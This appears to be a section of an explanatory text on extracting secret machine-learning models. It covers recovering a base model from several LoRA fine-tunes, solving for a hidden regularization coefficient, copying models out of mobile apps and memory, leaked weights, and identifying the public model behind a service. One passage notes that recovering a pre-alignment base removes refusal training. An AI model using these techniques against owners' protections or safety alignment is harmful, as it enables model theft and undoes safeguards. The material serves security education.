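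| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |

The developer publishes three fine-tunes. Version A changes the 5 to 8, B changes the 4 to 7, and C changes the 6 to 9. Each change has rank 1. Someone with only A and B can see that they differ in two weights, but the base could have had 5 and 4 there, with each version raising one weight, or 8 and 7, with each version lowering one. Version C shows that the base had 5 and 4. C has 5 and 4 in those places, so if the base had 8 and 7, C would have changed three weights, which a rank-1 change could not do in this layout.

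The team's method, Spectral DeTuning, solves the general problem by repeating two steps:

1. Subtract the current guess of the base from each fine-tune. Use singular value decomposition to find the largest patterns in the difference, as many as the rank of the LoRA, and treat them as that version's change.
2. Remove each version's estimated change, and average what remains to get a better guess.

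The first guess is the plain average of all the versions. In the example, this gives 6, 5 and 7 for the three weights, each 1 too high. Subtracting these averages from version A leaves 2, −1 and −1, and the largest pattern is the 2. Removing that from A lowers its 8 to 6. Doing the same for B and C and averaging again gives 5.33, 4.33 and 6.33. The error is now 1/3, and each further round divides it by three, so after 20 rounds it is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

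In this example, each version changed a single weight, so you could have spotted the answer by eye. A real LoRA usually changes every weight in a table a little, but the change still consists of a few patterns, and you can find them with the same steps.

The attacker doesn't need to know the ranks in advance. The difference between two fine-tunes contains only their two changes, so its rank is at most the sum of the ranks of those changes. Comparing every pair gives enough of these limits to work out the individual ranks, and this method gave the correct ranks in all of the hundreds of combinations the team tried. The comparison also identifies fine-tunes of a different base model. When the team mixed a fine-tune of Stable Diffusion 1.4 with fine-tunes of version 1.5, its differences from the others had full rank, so the team could exclude it.

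The table converts the team's average squared errors into a typical gap per weight.

| Base model | Fine-tunes used | Gap between a fine-tune and the base | Gap between the recovered and true base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision Transformer (image classifier) | 5 | 5 × 10⁻³ | 1 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (image generator) | 5 | 3 × 10⁻⁴ | 1 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Mistral-7B, trained on example conversations | 12 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | 6 × 10⁻⁹ |
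| Mistral-7B, trained on human-style preferences | 8 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 9 × 10⁻¹² |

The recovered weights are thousands of times closer to the base model's weights than the fine-tuned weights were. This comparison uses averages on a log scale, which limits the effect of a few layers that failed to converge, so some layers were recovered less accurately than the average suggests. But the recovered models also behaved like the originals. On a standard measure of how different two images look, the fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion scored 0.514 against the base model, and the recovered model scored 0.009.

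The attack uses no queries or training data and never runs the model. With a cluster of desktop graphics cards, the team could recover Mistral-7B in under five minutes.

By the item-by-item test, this is extraction, and it is more exact than almost anything an outsider has achieved through an API. But it hasn't yet been done to a model that was actually secret. All the base models in the tests were public, which let the team measure the errors. The Stable Diffusion fine-tunes were real ones from an online marketplace, but the team knew of no developer that had published several LoRA-aligned versions of a withheld model. Horwitz and colleagues also leave open whether anyone can reverse ordinary fine-tuning, which changes every weight without a limit on rank, and they expect that to be the hardest case.

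The safety argument is a bit weaker than the security one, because people who hold the weights of an aligned model can already retrain it to stop refusing. Recovering the unaligned original mainly saves them that work and gives them a cleaner result. A developer who wants to keep its base model secret can publish only one version, or fine-tune without LoRA. The team knew of no defence for versions people have already downloaded.

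### Public weights, secret training settings

A developer can publish a model and keep its hyperparameters private. *Stealing Hyperparameters in Machine Learning* (Wang and Gong, 2018) showed that the weights can reveal one of them, the regularization coefficient λ. This works because, as an earlier section explained, the pull of the data on each weight balances the pull of the penalty when training finishes.

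Take a model with one weight that predicts y as w·x. Its owner trained it to minimise

(sum of squared errors) + λw²

on two examples, x = 1 with y = 2, and x = 2 with y = 5. The published weight is 2, so the model predicts 2 and 4, and its errors are 0 and 1. At the minimum,

λ × w = sum of (x × error)

which is 2λ = 1 × 0 + 2 × 1, so λ = 1.

A model with more weights gives one such equation per weight, all with the same λ. The equations give slightly different values of λ because training rarely stops exactly at the minimum, so Wang and Gong use least squares to find the value that fits best. They tested values of λ from 0.001 to 1,000 on six public data sets. For the regression models, which predict a number, the estimates were off by less than one part in 10,000. The method also worked on small neural networks, though less precisely than on models whose best weights can be calculated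 directly from a formula. It worked just as well when they first had to extract the weights by solving equations.

Rounding the weights gave only limited protection. After the researchers rounded every weight to one decimal place, the estimate for LASSO, a common type of regression, was still within about 0.1% of the true value.

The attacker needs the training data as well as the weights, because the errors in the equation are errors on the training examples, and must also know which loss and penalty the owner used. These requirements are realistic for the target Wang and Gong had in mind, a cloud service that trains models on its customers' own data but keeps its method for choosing λ secret. Searching for a good λ costs much more than training one model. A customer can pay the service to train on a small sample, solve for λ, and then pay it to train on the full data using that λ. The researchers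 tried this with Amazon's machine learning service and got equally good models for much less money.

For an open-weight language model, the training data is usually secret too, so this calculation isn't possible. Training of large neural networks also often stops well short of a minimum, so the equation would be less reliable even with the data. Wang and Gong left other settings, such as the batch size, for future work.

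Solving for λ recovers a real secret, but by the definition given earlier it isn't model extraction.

### Models inside apps and phones

An owner who puts a model inside a phone app usually wants to keep it secret, but the user controls the phone and can copy the model file, take it apart, or watch the model run.

In *Mind Your Weight(s)*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020) collected 46,753 Android apps from one American and two Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that contained models. In 602 of these (41%), the models weren't encrypted, so anyone could get them by unpacking the app. The researchers counted a file as encrypted if its contents had around 7.99 or more bits of randomness per byte, out of a maximum of 8. Among apps with models, 26% on Google Play protected them, compared with 66% in the largest Chinese collection.

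Encryption often failed too, because the app has to decrypt the model before using it. The team ran apps on a phone and copied the decrypted model out of memory, usually just before the app released that memory. This worked even on models encrypted several times over. The paper's summary says the team could extract models from 66% of the protected apps. Elsewhere it says that 18 extracted models were in use in 347 apps, 43% of those with protected models. The higher figure probably covers only the apps the team ran.

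A model that many apps share is a single point of failure. The team found one encrypted model, which checks that the face in front of a camera is live, in 81 apps. Many of the other models read identity or bank cards, recognised faces or detected malware. Someone who obtains such a model can look for inputs that fool it, as the spammer did with the filter.

More recent studies suggest that the problem continues, although they count different things and don't form a trend:

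- *Protecting On-Device AI Inference* (2026), a review, describes an analysis of more than 200,000 Android apps that extracted 16,500 models. Taking models from app packages worked for 48.81% of all models and 33.83% of distinct ones.
- The same review reports that a tool called DeMistify could reuse the models of 1,250 out of 1,511 top apps, partly by getting round licence checks.
- Some developers compile a model into machine code, so that the app contains no recognisable model file. According to *Protecting On-Device AI Inference*, a tool called REDLC can turn such code back into an editable model, with 99% accuracy on 18 common designs.
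- *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026) looks at the hundreds of models that Apple ships as part of its operating systems, which sort text messages and analyse photos, among other things. Apple doesn't document their format. The researchers got them from Apple's firmware files, an iPhone X and a virtual device with Apple's restrictions removed.

An attacker who copies a model file may still not have a working product. Nayan, Guo and colleagues note in a 2024 survey that the attacker also has to work out what the model's inputs and outputs mean. Some apps require an account before they load the model, so copying it from memory can depend on luck. When Nayan and colleagues tried published attacks and defences on real models, some did worse than the original papers had claimed.

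An owner can keep the model inside a protected area of the phone's processor that other software can't read. These areas tend to be small and slow, and they can't easily use the graphics chip, which more than half of the apps in the 2020 study relied on. An owner can also add a watermark, a hidden mark that identifies the owner, to help prove ownership later, though it doesn't keep the weights secret. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds watermarks to models already inside apps, and it worked on 81.14% of 403 apps from Google Play.

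Someone who reads an encrypted model out of memory learns every weight the owner tried to withhold, without inferring any of them. If the developer left the file unencrypted in a free app, it's harder to say that anything was secret. The developer may not have meant to publish the model, but it gave a copy to everyone who installed the app, and a court might doubt that it took reasonable measures to protect a trade secret.

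### Leaked weights

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. Meta had described the architecture in a paper, so the weights were the main secret. About a week later somebody posted them on a public forum, and copies spread quickly. Meta sent takedown notices to some websites, but it could not recall files from people's computers.

A leak ends secrecy only for what was leaked. After LLaMA's weights leaked, working them out through an API would have been pointless, but Meta could still keep its training data and later models secret. The person who leaked the files broke a confidence, and Meta could also object to people who used the weights against its licence. In July 2023, Meta published the weights of the next version, Llama 2, for anyone who accepted the licence.

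In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to a public repository. Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French company Mistral, said that an employee of an early customer had leaked a watermarked copy of an old Mistral model, which the company had retrained from Llama 2. Because Llama 2 was already public, the leak exposed only Mistral's changes to it. The leaked copy was also quantised, meaning that someone had rounded its weights to save space. The more precise original weights stayed private, but the rounded ones were good enough for most uses.

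If the owner of a leaked model fine-tunes it to make their next product, anyone trying to clone that product already has the base model. Starting from new weights would remove that advantage but require a full training run.

### A public model behind a private service

Some services don't disclose which model they run. Suppose a company sells a writing assistant as its own invention, but it is an open-weight model with a new name. The model's weights and architecture are public, so the company's secret is which public model it uses.

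If the only secret is which downloadable model a service uses, a customer can find out with very little information. Choosing one model from 1,000 candidates takes about 10 bits, the equivalent of ten yes-or-no answers, while the weights of a model with 7 billion parameters, at 16 bits each, take up 112 billion bits. The customer can download each likely candidate and compare its answers with the service's. If the service reports how many tokens it charges for, the counts can rule out models that divide text differently. If it returns scores, the customer can run a more precise test, because the scores carry the signature of the last layer.

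Asking the assistant which model it is gives weaker evidence, because the company can instruct it to use another name, and a model trained on a rival's answers may give the rival's name. Fine-tuning also makes the comparison less clear, so a customer may be able to identify the model's family but not its exact version.

The customer who identifies the model ends up with an exact copy of its weights, but the developer had already published them and the service never controlled them. The customer has learned only which model the service uses. Yet this would be the most complete extraction possible if extraction meant only ending up with the weights behind a service. Zhao and colleagues describe extraction as inferring a model's properties, which may include its architecture, and identification seems to fit that description too.

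Which public model a company uses may still matter a great deal, even if it takes only ten bits to specify. A spammer who learns which public filter an email company uses can read the filter's weights and use them in white-box attacks. The company should therefore plan for someone finding out which filter it uses.

### The cases compared

| Case | What is secret | How an outsider can learn it | Verdict |
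|---|---|---|---|
| Public architecture, private weights | The weights | Queries or side channels | Extraction |
| Private fine-tune of a public base | The changes to the base, and the data behind them | Training a copy of the base on the service's answers | Cloning, unless someone solves for the changes |
| Published fine-tunes of a private base | The base weights | Comparing several LoRA versions, as Horwitz and colleagues did | Extraction, without a single query |
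| Published weights, private training settings | λ and other settings | Solving for λ with the weights and training data, as Wang and Gong did | Recovers a secret that isn't part of the model |
| Model inside an app or phone | The weights, if the owner protects them | Unpacking the app or reading its memory, as Sun and colleagues did | Full recovery by taking the file; little was secret if the file was unencrypted |
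| Leaked weights | Later versions, data and settings | Downloading the leak reveals only the leaked version | The leaker took a secret; later downloaders extract nothing |
| Public model behind a private service | Which model it is | Comparing its answers with those of candidates | Identification, not extraction |
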